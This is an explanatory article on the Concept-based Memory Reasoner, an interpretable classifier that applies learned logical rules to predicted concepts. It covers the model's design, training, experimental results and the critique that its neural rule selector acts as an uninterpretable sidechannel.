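# Pietro Barbiero and the Concept-based Memory Reasoner: rules that can be checked before deployment

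## Concept-based models and the problem the paper set out to solve

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) is a machine-learning classifier that reaches its answers through logical rules. From an input such as a photograph, it predicts human-readable properties ("red", "round"), selects a rule from a fixed list learned in training, and applies the rule to those properties to get a yes-or-no answer ("apple" or "not apple"). Debot, Barbiero and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They claim that because every rule can be read in advance, people can prove properties of the model's decisions before deploying it. David Debot, the first of the paper's six authors, and Giuseppe Marra, the last, are listed at KU Leuven in Belgium. Pietro Barbiero, the second, is listed at the Università della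 Svizzera italiana in Switzerland and the University of Cambridge. By 2025 Barbiero was a Swiss Postdoctoral Fellow at IBM Research in Switzerland, according to the tutorial slides of Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga (2025), *Foundations of Interpretable Models*.

### Concept bottleneck models

CMR builds on the concept bottleneck model, an older design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The model applies two functions in sequence. The concept encoder *g*, a neural network, uses the raw input *x* to predict *k* concepts, which are human-readable properties it has learned to recognize. The task predictor *f* then turns those predictions into the final answer, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). In Debot and colleagues' example, the encoder predicts "red" and "round" from the pixels of an image, and the task predictor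 uses those concepts to predict "apple". An output of 0.8 for "red" means an 80% probability that the object is red. The image can influence the answer only through these few numbers, which form the bottleneck. An explanation can therefore refer to concepts, such as "red and round were both active", rather than to counts of red pixels.

Training requires examples labelled with the concepts as well as the answer. After training, the model predicts the concepts itself, but a person can still overrule it. Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses a model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and notices that it has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur. The radiologist changes the value for "bone spur", and the task predictor computes a new grade from the corrected concepts. To measure the benefit, Koh and colleagues simulated the expert by replacing predicted values with recorded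 true ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error (the root mean square error, on a scale from 0 to 3) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit depends on how well the model's concepts match the human ones. In a model trained with far more weight on the grade than on the concepts, substituting the true values made the grades slightly less accurate.

The bottleneck need not reduce accuracy much. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than an ordinary network. On a task with 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. But these were favourable cases, because radiologists use the ten X-ray concepts directly when they assign the grade, and the bird data came with 112 attributes.

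Many tasks have no such list, and a concept set that leaves out information needed for the task is called incomplete. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built such a task from photographs of celebrities, with six concepts and 256 possible classes. Six true-or-false values have only 64 combinations, so a task predictor that works from them alone can output at most 64 of the 256 classes, however large or well trained it is. Koh and colleagues had already suggested adding a direct connection from the raw input to the answer. This is a sidechannel, meaning any path by which information reaches the answer without passing through the concepts. They also noted that a person who corrects "bone spur" can then no longer be sure of the effect, since the direct connection may carry its own estimate of the bone spur.

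### The choice of task predictor

Even with a complete concept set, someone has to choose the function *f*, and Debot and colleagues saw a defect in each of the usual options.

A linear layer multiplies each concept by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Anyone can read the weights, but the function is too weak for many tasks. For example, it cannot answer "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is true. The score *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *b* would have to be positive when only *c*₁ is true and when only *c*₂ is true, and adding these two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. The score would also have to be zero or less when neither or both are true, and adding those two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result.

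A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the concepts, handles this case easily and stays readable, but it is hard to train together with the encoder. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and a tree's all-or-nothing branches provide no such direction. Designers therefore fit the tree after training the encoder, so the tree's mistakes do nothing to improve the encoder. For most datasets in their own comparisons, Debot and colleagues had to do this too, first training a fully neural concept bottleneck model and then fitting a tree to its concept predictions.

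The remaining option is to make the task predictor a neural network as well. It can learn complex combinations of concepts and trains jointly with the encoder. But nobody can read from its weights how it combines "red" and "round", so the step from concepts to prediction has the opacity that the concepts were meant to remove.

### Two earlier models

Before CMR, Barbiero had worked on two attempts to solve this problem. Everyone who wrote the CMR paper except Debot had also worked on the first, the Concept Embedding Model of 2022, so the criticisms below come largely from people who developed it.

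That model deals with incomplete concept sets by giving each concept more room. Instead of a single number it uses a vector, a list of numbers that the field calls an embedding. For each concept *i* the network computes one vector *c*ᵢ⁺ for the case that the concept is true, another vector *c*ᵢ⁻ for the case that it is false, and a probability *p*ᵢ that it is true. It then passes on the mixture

*c*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ *c*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) *c*ᵢ⁻

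and a linear layer computes the answer from all the mixtures together. Corrections remain possible. If the model assigns a concept a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows it to be true, the expert sets *p*ᵢ to 1 and the mixture becomes *c*ᵢ⁺. The gain in accuracy was large where concepts were missing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report improvements of up to 45% over bottleneck models with single numbers on a synthetic task, and on the celebrity photographs their model beat even a network trained without any concepts.

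The drawback is that nobody knows what the vectors contain. A vector for "yellow" might begin 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, and none of these numbers has a meaning of its own, so the weights of the linear layer cannot be interpreted either. The results of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the vectors carry information beyond the concepts, although the researchers maintain that all information still flows through the concepts because the concept labels supervise the whole vector. Among birds with white wings, the vectors for "has white wings" formed smaller clusters by species, a distinction the concept does not express. When the researchers deliberately set a few concepts to the wrong value, accuracy fell only a little, and they suggest that the "incorrect" vectors still carried information about the task. This makes the model robust to human mistakes, but it also makes the vectors a sidechannel,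 because a person who reads "white wings: true" does not see the information about species that the vector also carries.

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, kept the vectors but used them only to construct a logical rule. Their Deep Concept Reasoner then evaluates that rule on the truth values of the concepts. Each rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. The paper's example defines a banana as "not round and yellow", given the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". In this rule, "yellow" is positive (it must be true), "round" is negative (it must be false), and "soft" is irrelevant. For every input, one small neural network computes from each concept's vector whether the concept is relevant, and another computes whether it should be true or false. If an object is soft, yellow and not round, both conditions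 hold and the model answers "banana"; the value of "soft" has no effect.

The Deep Concept Reasoner improves on the Concept Embedding Model because the reader can see the exact logical step from concepts to answer. On a standard test, adding two handwritten digits, it reached 97.4% accuracy while learning its rules from data. The best competing system, which was given the rules of addition, reached 98.0%.

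Its weakness is that it generates a rule only after receiving an input. Each new photograph produces new vectors, which may lead to a different rule. Barbiero and colleagues proposed to describe the model's overall behaviour by collecting the rules it generates on its training data and joining them with "or". For the sum 17 this gives "the first digit is 9 and the second is 8, or the first is 8 and the second is 9", which is exactly right. But they call the result an approximation, and concede that the model's global behaviour "may not be directly interpretable", because a new image may produce a rule that no training example did. Listing every possible rule does not help either. With three concepts and three possible roles for each, there are only 27 rules, but the list excludes no behaviour because it includes "yellow" on its own and the rule with no conditions.

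### Local and global interpretability

A model is locally interpretable if a person can understand how it behaves on one given input, and globally interpretable if a person can understand how it behaves on every possible input. Debot and colleagues count a bottleneck model with a neural task predictor as locally interpretable, because a user can change the concepts for one photograph and see how the answer changes. The Deep Concept Reasoner improves local interpretability by providing a complete rule, but still only for one input at a time.

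A proof before deployment has to cover unseen inputs. Suppose a buyer wants an assurance that the model will never answer "apple" when the concept "blue" is active. With a local reading, the buyer can find an acceptable rule for each of a thousand photographs and still not be certain about the next one. But if the model can use only two rules for "apple", "red and round and not blue" and "green and round and not blue", the assurance holds for every input, because both rules fail whenever "blue" is active. In *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*, Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) phrase the test as "Does a property hold no matter which rule is selected?"

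Debot and colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast when they write that existing models can be verified only at prediction time. A decision tree is a fixed set of rules, as Barbiero and colleagues noted in 2023, so the same kind of check would work on it. A neural task predictor can also be checked by running every combination of concepts, if it receives only a few concepts and all are true or false. Twelve concepts give 4,096 combinations, but the 112 concepts in the bird data give about 5 × 10³³, far too many to run. It seems fairer to say that no earlier model had combined rules that people can read in advance with joint training and good accuracy on incomplete concept sets. This gap is narrower than the one the paper describes, but still worth filling.

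How easily a property can be checked also depends on whether it is stated in terms of concepts or pixels. Debot and colleagues contrast "never predict class 'apple' when the concept 'blue' is active" with never predicting "apple" when the image has fewer than ten red pixels. The rules include the concept "blue", so a reader can compare the first property with them directly. They do not include pixels, so proving the second property would require analysing the concept encoder, which is an opaque neural network. Testing every possible image is not feasible either. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, point out that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of input features. An image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels already has 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, versions. The property about "blue" is easier to check,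 but it concerns the encoder's prediction of blue rather than the object's actual colour.

### The parts of CMR

CMR keeps the concept encoder of a bottleneck model but replaces the task predictor, which could compute anything, with a choice among stored rules. A learned memory called the rulebook holds all the rules the model can use for a task. A second neural network, the rule selector, takes the raw input and assigns a weight to each rule. The last step, symbolic evaluation, uses no neural network. It checks whether the concepts satisfy each rule, and the model's output is the average of the results under the selector's weights. With the concepts "red", "square" and "table", a rule for "apple" might require "red" and "not square" and ignore "table", so that a red, round object counts as an apple whether or not it is on a table. Debot and colleagues write the model as a product of three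 probabilities. With *x* for the input, *c* for the concepts, *r* for the rule and *y* for the answer, the concept encoder supplies *p*(*c* | *x*), the selection of a rule from the rulebook supplies *p*(*r* | *x*), and the symbolic evaluation supplies *p*(*y* | *c*, *r*). Because rule selection also depends on *x*, CMR can use information that an incomplete concept set leaves out.

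## How rules are stored, learned and corrected

For each answer, such as "apple", the rulebook has a fixed number of slots, each holding one rule. The model stores each rule as a rule embedding, a vector of 100 to 1,000 learned numbers that a person cannot interpret. A small neural network, the decoder, uses this vector to calculate the probabilities that each concept's role in the rule is positive, negative or irrelevant. For "red" they might be 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. After training, the model keeps only the most likely role for each concept, so this rule would require "red". Unlike the rules of the Deep Concept Reasoner, the stored rules do not depend on the input, so a person can decode every slot once and print the complete list.

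Storing the roles separately also saves space. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of concepts. They make this point about H-CMR, their successor to CMR. The 112 concepts in the bird data allow 3¹¹², or roughly 3 × 10⁵³, rules, but a slot takes only 336 numbers, three probabilities for each concept.

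### Evaluating a rule

The model evaluates a rule by multiplying one factor per concept:

truth of the rule = ∏ᵢ *v*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability that concept *i* is true, and *v*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ if the concept is positive in the rule, 1 − *p*ᵢ if it is negative and 1 if it is irrelevant. Suppose the encoder predicts 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "round" and 0.1 for "blue". The rule "red and not blue" scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, and "round and not blue" scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the selector gives these rules weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the model's output is 0.783. The empty rule, in which every concept is irrelevant, always scores 1.

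In their experiments, CMR's developers used hard concepts, rounding each prediction to true or false at 50%, because a soft value such as 0.81 can carry information about the image that is unrelated to the concept. With hard concepts, both example rules are true and the output is 1.

### What training rewards

Training adjusts the encoder, the selector, the rule embeddings and the decoder together. In its basic form, it maximizes the following quantity, summed over all training examples:

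Σᵢ log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *x*) + log Σₛ *p*(*s* | *x*) *A*ₛ

The sum over concepts rewards the encoder for assigning a high probability to the labelled value of each concept. In the other part, *p*(*s* | *x*) is the selector's weight for the rule in slot *s*, and *A*ₛ is the probability that this rule gives the correct answer. This part is high when the selector gives most weight to rules that answer correctly. A rule that would give the wrong answer does not lower this part on examples where the selector gives it no weight.

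The roles remain probabilities during training, so *A*ₛ changes smoothly and gradient descent can improve the rules. When the correct answer is "yes", *A*ₛ is the product, over all concepts, of the probability that the concept's role fits its value. With the probabilities above, the factor for "red" is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 if the object is red and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 if it is not. When the correct answer is "no", *A*ₛ is one minus the product.

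*A*ₛ is an average over every rule that the slot could represent. Because the model treats the roles within a slot as independent, this average reduces to a product of three-term sums, and the computation needed for training grows only with the number of concepts times the number of rules. H-CMR also uses rules to define concepts in terms of other concepts, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of concepts.

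On the restaurant reviews and the bird and celebrity photographs, the developers trained the rules on the encoder's rounded predictions instead of the true labels, to make the model robust to the encoder's mistakes. They also periodically reset the selector to new starting values so that training could escape poor early choices. They did this every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) on the reviews and every 40 on digit sums.

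### Rules that resemble typical examples

Accuracy alone often cannot settle which rule to learn. If every apple that uses a certain rule happens to be red, a rule that requires "red" and a rule that ignores it are equally accurate on those apples. CMR's developers preferred the fuller rule because they wanted each rule to describe a prototype, a typical positive example. They therefore added a factor *T*ₛ for resemblance and a weight β for accuracy:

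Σᵢ log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *x*) + log Σₛ *p*(*s* | *x*) *A*ₛᵝ *T*ₛ

*T*ₛ is again a product over the concepts. If a concept is true in the example, "positive" scores 1, "irrelevant" scores 0.5 and "negative" scores 0. If the concept is false, the scores for "positive" and "negative" swap. For the red apples, *T*ₛ breaks the tie in favour of requiring "red".

Suppose that a red apple and a green apple use the same rule. "Positive" scores 1 for the red apple and 0 for the green one, so the product of its scores is 0. "Irrelevant" scores 0.5 for both, which gives 0.25. But because roles are still probabilities at this stage, an even split between "positive" and "negative" also scores 0.5 for both. *T*ₛ alone therefore doesn't distinguish ignoring the colour from an even mixture of the two opposite roles. The accuracy factor is higher for "irrelevant", because that role fits both apples with probability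 1, while the mixture fits each with probability 0.5.

*T*ₛ applies only when the correct answer is "yes". The answer is "no" when the conjunction fails, so a rule that correctly rejects a blue cube must contradict at least one of the cube's concepts. Rewarding resemblance between the rule and the cube would work against accuracy. The model therefore learns prototypes of apples but not of things that are not apples. The developers acknowledge that they have not explored explanations for negative answers.

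The developers used values of β from 0.1 on digit sums to 30 on celebrity photographs. If *T*ₛ dominates, they warn, the model may learn rules that in practice serve only to answer "yes". A larger β also makes it easier to ignore a concept that the encoder predicts unreliably. The formula allows a rough calculation of how much easier. Suppose a concept is true in *k* positive examples that use a rule and false in one. Training makes "positive" the likeliest role only if *k* is greater than 3(β + 1), which is 6 when β is 1 and 93 when β is 30. Above that threshold, the final rule requires the concept and fails on the exception. (In H-CMR the exponent β is on the resemblance factor instead, so a larger value there has the opposite effect.)

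### The rules that CMR found

Two datasets have known correct rules. In MNIST+, CMR adds two handwritten digits, using 20 concepts (ten possible values for each digit) to predict one of 19 sums. In C-MNIST, it decides whether a single digit, coloured red or green at random, is odd or even. CMR found all the correct rules in all three runs on each dataset.

One of CMR's rules for the sum 3 requires the first digit to be 2, the second to be 1 and the other 18 concepts to be false. The resemblance factor explains the 18 negations, since the two positive conditions would be enough whenever the encoder recognizes exactly one value for each digit. On C-MNIST, CMR learned one rule for each even digit and one for each odd digit. It treated both colours as irrelevant in every rule because, as with the two apples, colour varies within a group, with some 2s red and others green.

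The developers also removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST+, so no rule could express 1 + 3. CMR learned instead that the sum can be 4 when one digit is a 3 and the concepts show no other digit. It learned the same condition for the sum 3, to cover 3 + 0. The rules cannot distinguish these cases, so the model depends on the selector to choose the right one. CMR still found every correct rule for sums from 11 to 18, which never involve a 0 or a 1.

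CMR's recovery of the correct rules is a success, with two qualifications. The perfect record comes from settings for β, the number of rules and the size of the embeddings that the developers chose partly by looking at the rules that came out. CMR also had labels for every concept. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model without concept labels can learn both the wrong concepts and the wrong rule. In its example, a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training data contain no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can reach perfect accuracy in training by recognizing only whether each digit is odd and subtracting the second result from the first, but it then fails on the missing pairs.

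In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) later trained CMR on digit sums and penalized any difference between its usual answer and the answer from all its rules joined with "or". A complete set of correct rules would satisfy this penalty without any loss of accuracy, but CMR seemed unable to learn one. They then took rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts, inserted them into CMR and let it learn three more. This version was almost perfectly accurate, and the penalty barely reduced its accuracy. The experiment suggests that gradient descent may fail to find the correct rules even when the rulebook can represent them. It does not contradict the original result, because Debot and Marra had switched off the resemblance factor.

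Nobody knows the correct rules for the birds, the celebrity photographs or CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, so the developers judged the rules by reading them and found them meaningful. Many look sensible. The rule for the Laysan albatross requires features including white underparts, a white throat and black eyes, and one rule for a positive review requires that neither the food nor the ambience be bad. But another rule for a positive review requires bad food and service that is not good. The developers report no measure of meaningfulness and no ratings by outside readers, so their judgment is much weaker evidence than the results on digits.

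### Correcting the rules

People can also add their own rules to a rulebook. In H-CMR, for example, an expert can force a concept into a rule by setting the probability of "positive" to 1 and the other two probabilities to 0, and can specify a whole rule this way.

CMR's developers tested the effect of adding rules on MNIST+. They allowed the model at most nine rules per sum, and after 300 epochs some of its rules were wrong. A typical faulty rule for the sum 3 ignored whether the first digit was 1 or 3 and whether the second was 2 or 0, and required every other concept to be false. The selector used this rule for both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, although 1 + 0 and 3 + 2 also satisfy it. They then used an automatic check to find the missing correct rules, added all except one, and trained the model for another 100 epochs.

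In every run, CMR learned to use the added rules, and its own faulty rules became correct. The resemblance factor helps explain this correction. Once the model had a separate rule for 1 + 2, only 3 + 0 still used the faulty one, so training favoured a rule that required the first digit to be 3 and the second to be 0.

This test was easy in one respect, because the developers already had the full list of correct rules, which an expert on birds or restaurant reviews would not have. The shortage of slots also does not fully explain the original mistakes. Only the sum 9, with ten correct rules, needs more than the nine slots available. The sum 3 has four correct rules, which would have fitted, so the model had not used its slots well.

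Added rules can also make up for missing labels. For a digit-addition task, Debot and colleagues gave H-CMR a set of rules that define 18 of the concepts in terms of ten others. The model then stayed accurate even when the training data included few concept labels.

### A test with rules from a decision tree

The developers tested how much CMR gains from learning its own rules. They trained a decision tree on CEBaB, using six of the twelve concepts and one of the two answers. They then compared the tree with three versions of CMR: one with only the tree's rules, one that had the tree's rules and could learn 15 more, and one that learned all 15 of its rules itself.

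The tree had the lowest accuracy. CMR with only the tree's rules was more accurate, which the developers attribute to the selector, since the rules were the same. The two versions that could learn rules were more accurate still, and about equal to each other. The developers conclude that learning rules together with the rest of the model improves accuracy.

The gain in scores may not come from better descriptions of good and bad reviews. CMR can also learn an empty rule, which lets the selector answer "yes" to any review regardless of its concepts. In the main CEBaB experiment, it learned an empty rule for each answer. In another test on CEBaB, changing the number of rules made little difference to accuracy.

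### Correcting the concepts

A person can also correct the concepts instead of the rules, as in the example of the radiologist and the bone spur. The developers simulated this on MNIST+ by replacing all predicted concepts with the true ones.

| Model | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model with a neural task predictor | 97.41% | 100% |
| CMR | 97.25% | 100% |
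| Concept Embedding Model | 92.44% | 94.68% |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.70% | 94.11% |

CMR benefits fully from the corrections, unlike the two earlier models that Barbiero worked on. But the ordinary bottleneck model does just as well, so this result does not require readable rules. MNIST+ was also a favourable case, because the selector there used only the concept predictions. The developers left a broader study of concept corrections to future work.

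CMR predicts each concept separately, so if a person corrects "pedestrian present", the prediction for "danger in front" stays the same, even if one depends on the other. H-CMR was designed to remove this limitation. It learns which concepts to predict from which others, so correcting one concept can change the predictions for concepts that depend on it directly or indirectly. In tests on four datasets, Debot and colleagues found that corrections improved the remaining concept predictions far more in H-CMR than in a network that, like CMR, predicts each concept separately.

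## How the model chooses a rule, and what that choice hides

The rulebook fixes which rules CMR can use, but the rule selector determines how much each of them counts for a given input. In most experiments by Debot and colleagues, two neural layers first turn the input into an embedding, and both the concept encoder and the selector work from it. For each answer, such as "apple", the selector computes one number per rule. A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1, then converts these numbers into the rules' weights. The output is the weighted sum of the rules' scores:

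output = Σₛ *p*(*s* | *x*) × (score of rule *s*)

In the apple example, the two rules scored 0.81 and 0.72, and the output was 0.783. The output is a weighted average of the scores, so no other weights could move it outside the range from 0.72 to 0.81. The selector has little effect here because the two rules have similar scores. If the rulebook also contained the empty rule, which scores 1, and a rule that requires "blue", which scores 0.1, the selector could put the output anywhere between 0.1 and 1. With hard concepts, the range would be 0 to 1, and the output would be the total weight on the rules that the object satisfies.

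The selector's influence depends on how much the rules disagree, so a proof about the model has to hold whichever rule the selector gives the most weight. Because the output is a weighted average, a single rule explains an answer only if it has nearly all the weight.

### Three rules are enough for any answer

Debot and colleagues prove that CMR is a universal binary classifier if the rulebook has room for three rules. This means that it can reproduce any yes-or-no decision about the raw input that an ordinary neural network could make, however poor its concepts are. The proof uses these rules:

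- the empty rule, which always answers "yes";
- a rule that requires every concept to be true;
- a rule that requires every concept to be false.

If the right answer for an input is "yes", the selector puts all its weight on the empty rule, and the output is 1. If the right answer is "no" and at least one concept is false, the selector chooses the rule that requires all of them to be true. If the right answer is "no" and every concept is true, it chooses the rule that requires all of them to be false. In either case, the rule fails and the output is 0. The selector needs to compute only the right answer and whether all the predicted concepts are true. Both depend only on the input, and a large enough neural network can approximate any such function.

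Forcing a "no" takes two rules because each concept has only one role in a rule. A rule cannot require both "red" and "not red", so no single rule fails for every combination of concepts.

The developers acknowledge that with these three rules the selector would in effect choose the answer, and that CMR's interpretability therefore depends entirely on the rules it learns. The theorem proves only that such a rulebook is possible, but the one CMR learned for restaurant reviews comes close to it. For both "positive" and "negative" it contains the empty rule and at least one rule that requires the food to be unknown, bad and good at the same time. No sensible set of concept predictions satisfies such a rule, so the selector can give either verdict on any review regardless of its concepts. The rulebook alone is not enough to tell how often this happens.

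### Accuracy

The developers trained each model three times from different starting points and gave all the concept-based models hard concepts. The models received the output of ResNet18, a small image network trained beforehand, for the celebrity photographs (CelebA) and the birds (CUB), and the output of BERT, an early language model, for the reviews (CEBaB). The bird task covered only the first ten of the 200 species. In the table, MNIST+* is digit addition without the concepts for 0 and 1, and XGBoost combines many decision trees.

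| Dataset | CMR | Best other concept-based model | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST+ | 97.25 | 97.41 (neural task predictor) | 83.26 |
| MNIST+* | 94.65 | 92.94 (Concept Embedding Model) | 83.26 |
| CelebA | 63.17 | 65.44 (Concept Embedding Model) | 65.33 |
| CUB | 60.07 | 62.97 (XGBoost) | 64.07 |
| CEBaB | 85.14 | 83.80 (XGBoost) | 88.67 |

The CUB row gives the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, and guessing would score 50. None of the models did well on CUB. The other rows give the percentage of inputs for which the model got every answer right. On CelebA, the model had to get black hair, wavy hair and sex all correct, which partly explains the low figures. On C-MNIST, the task with coloured digits, every model scored about 99%.

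CMR comes first among the concept-based models in only two rows, but it is never more than three points behind the best of them, and none of the others is as consistent. The Concept Embedding Model, the only one to beat CMR on CelebA, trails it by about five points on MNIST+ and three on the bird dataset.

CMR's lead over the network without concepts on digit addition means little. That network averaged 83.26% with a standard error of 8.71 points, so its runs must have differed widely. It also learned from the sums alone, while the concept-based models had a label for each digit. The Deep Concept Reasoner scored 90.70% on MNIST+, but its own paper reports 97.4% on digit addition. Some of the gaps may come from how CMR's developers set up the other models.

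An earlier version of the CMR paper reported slightly higher figures for CMR on three datasets (97.52, 95.47 and 63.56) and called its trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "comparable" to that of other models. The later version reports lower figures but calls the trade-off "better", although "comparable" fits the table more closely.

### Where the accuracy comes from when concepts are missing

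CMR most clearly outperforms ordinary bottleneck models when the concept set is incomplete. The developers reduced the CelebA concepts in steps from 37 to one. CMR's accuracy stayed high throughout, while the accuracy of strict bottleneck models fell sharply.

The one remaining concept was "5 o'clock shadow", or stubble. CMR learned three rules for "black hair": always, if there is stubble, and if there is no stubble. It learned the same three for "male" and "wavy hair". These are the rules the proof gives for a single concept. The selector labels a clean-shaven person black-haired by choosing "always", and not black-haired by choosing "if there is stubble". The rules contain no information about hair, so all the model's information about hair colour comes from the selector. The developers concede that these rules are not meaningful, but add that it makes sense for CMR to learn them when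 it has only one concept.

The same thing happens in a milder form on MNIST+*. CMR has identical rules for the sums 3 and 4, so the selector has to distinguish 3 + 0 from 3 + 1. On this dataset the selector received the image embedding rather than the concept predictions, so it could learn to distinguish a 0 from a 1 without a label for either.

A rough calculation of how much this contributes can assume that all ten digits are equally common and that the concepts are always right. Of the 100 possible pairs, 64 contain neither a 0 nor a 1, and the concepts determine their sums. Another 32 contain one such digit, and a model that sees only the concepts has to guess between two sums, so it gets 16 right. For the last four pairs (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1), always guessing 1 is right twice. The best possible accuracy from concepts alone is therefore about 82%. CMR reached 94.65%, so at least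 12 points came from information that is not in its rules.

### The case that a user can still forecast the model

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) offers a general defence of designs like this one. It defines a system as interpretable to a user if the user can interact with it and accurately predict its outputs. More formally, the user must get the same result by running the system and translating its output into human terms as by translating the input first and reasoning from there unaided. In the paper's example, Donald Duck has a thermostat without a manual. Once he learns that position 6 on the wheel means a lot of heat, he can predict that position 6 will make him too hot, which matches the display. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) uses the same test.

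Since nobody can check every case, the paper proposes dividing the system into simple parts and showing the user one at a time. Its example is a thermostat with 365 knobs. Only one knob is active each day, and a light shows which. The device can be as complicated as its designers like, but its user, Donald, has to understand only one knob at a time. Barbiero and colleagues name CMR as a design of this type, with rules in place of knobs.

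They also distinguish two kinds of transparency. A model has semantic transparency if its variables mean something to the user, as "red" and "round" do. It has functional transparency if the user also understands how the model combines the variables, well enough to change part of the function and predict the effect. CMR's rules are functionally transparent. For example, someone who changes "blue" from negative to irrelevant in a rule for "apple" can predict that the rule will now accept blue objects.

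The defence works for the step from a chosen rule to an answer. It works less well for the whole model, because the comparison with the light leaves out how the rule is chosen. In CMR a neural network, the selector, chooses it, and the user learns which rule is active only after the network has processed the input. Suppose a user knows that the concepts for an image show a 3 and nothing else. Before the selector has run, the user cannot predict whether CMR will give the sum as 3 or 4. Afterwards the prediction is easy, but mostly because the choice of rule has already determined the answer. When the selector uses the empty rule, the user can predict "yes" with certainty but cannot tell why the model gives that answer.

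Barbiero and colleagues would reply that a person can understand one step of a process without understanding the earlier ones, just as Donald can use a thermostat without knowing electronics. They treat the production of concepts and rules as a separate step that needs its own check. This division is reasonable, but nobody has supplied that check for the selector. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga make a more careful claim, that a fixed memory makes the possible rules finite and verifiable, but the choice among them still depends on the input.

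### The selector as a sidechannel

Debot and Marra, who both co-wrote *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, took a more critical view of the selector eight months later in their 2025 paper on sidechannels. They again ask whether a person can understand the function that produces the answer, and CMR passes because its rules are readable. But they also ask whether everything that enters the function has a human meaning. Concepts do, because training matches them to human labels. The selector has no labels showing which rule is right for a photograph, so they class its choice as an uninterpretable sidechannel. They do so even when a sidechannel takes a simple form, such as a logic rule, or is computed from the same information as the concepts. If five concepts are all true and the model applies a rule that requires all five, a reader still cannot tell why it did not use a rule with two of them,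 or the empty rule.

They measure the problem by comparing two versions of the same model. One works as usual, and in the other the sidechannel no longer depends on the input, so the input can affect the answer only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which both versions give the same answer. A score of 100% means removing the sidechannel never changes a decision. The score is an estimate from test data. With 1,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, puts the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence.

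For CMR, the version without a sidechannel applies every rule and outputs "yes" if any of them holds. With the one-concept CelebA rulebook, it would label everyone black-haired, male and wavy-haired, because the rules for each of these labels include "always". It would agree with the full model only when the full model also outputs "yes". It should do much better with the complete rulebooks that CMR learned for digit addition, since correct rules joined with "or" give the right sum without a selector.

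The penalty that Debot and Marra tried on CMR's digit sums is meant to raise this score, and a person sets its weight to decide how much accuracy to give up. They tested five kinds of model with sidechannels on CelebA and on digit addition. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even those with a neural task predictor on digit addition, which could have solved the task from the concepts alone. The penalty raised the scores substantially, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In a simple linear model that predicts whether a celebrity is young, it moved most of the weight from unnamed quantities to concepts such as "gray hair", and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

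CMR was one of the five. On digit addition, it ended up either accurate but heavily dependent on the selector, or independent of the selector but inaccurate. The variant that takes its rules from a decision tree, which Debot and Marra call CMR*, was nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence. Neither version used the resemblance factor.

Another experiment suggests that the selector's choice is least informative when the answer is "no". In *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models* (2024), Debot and Marra called CMR's training a "difficult optimization problem" and built a hybrid to make it easier. One half of the hybrid generates a new rule for every input, as the Deep Concept Reasoner does, and the other half selects a rule from a rulebook. Training pushes the generated rule towards the selected one. The two corresponded for 98.9% of positive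 examples but only 74.2% of negative ones. A likely reason is that any failing rule gives a correct "no", and the resemblance factor applies only to positive examples, so little in training favours one failing rule over another.

### Whether a sidechannel is a fault

Some researchers think such information need not be removed. Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will often be too inaccurate to be worth explaining. On this view, the extra information is benign if it supplies what the concepts leave out and stays separate from the part of the model that a person changes when correcting a concept.

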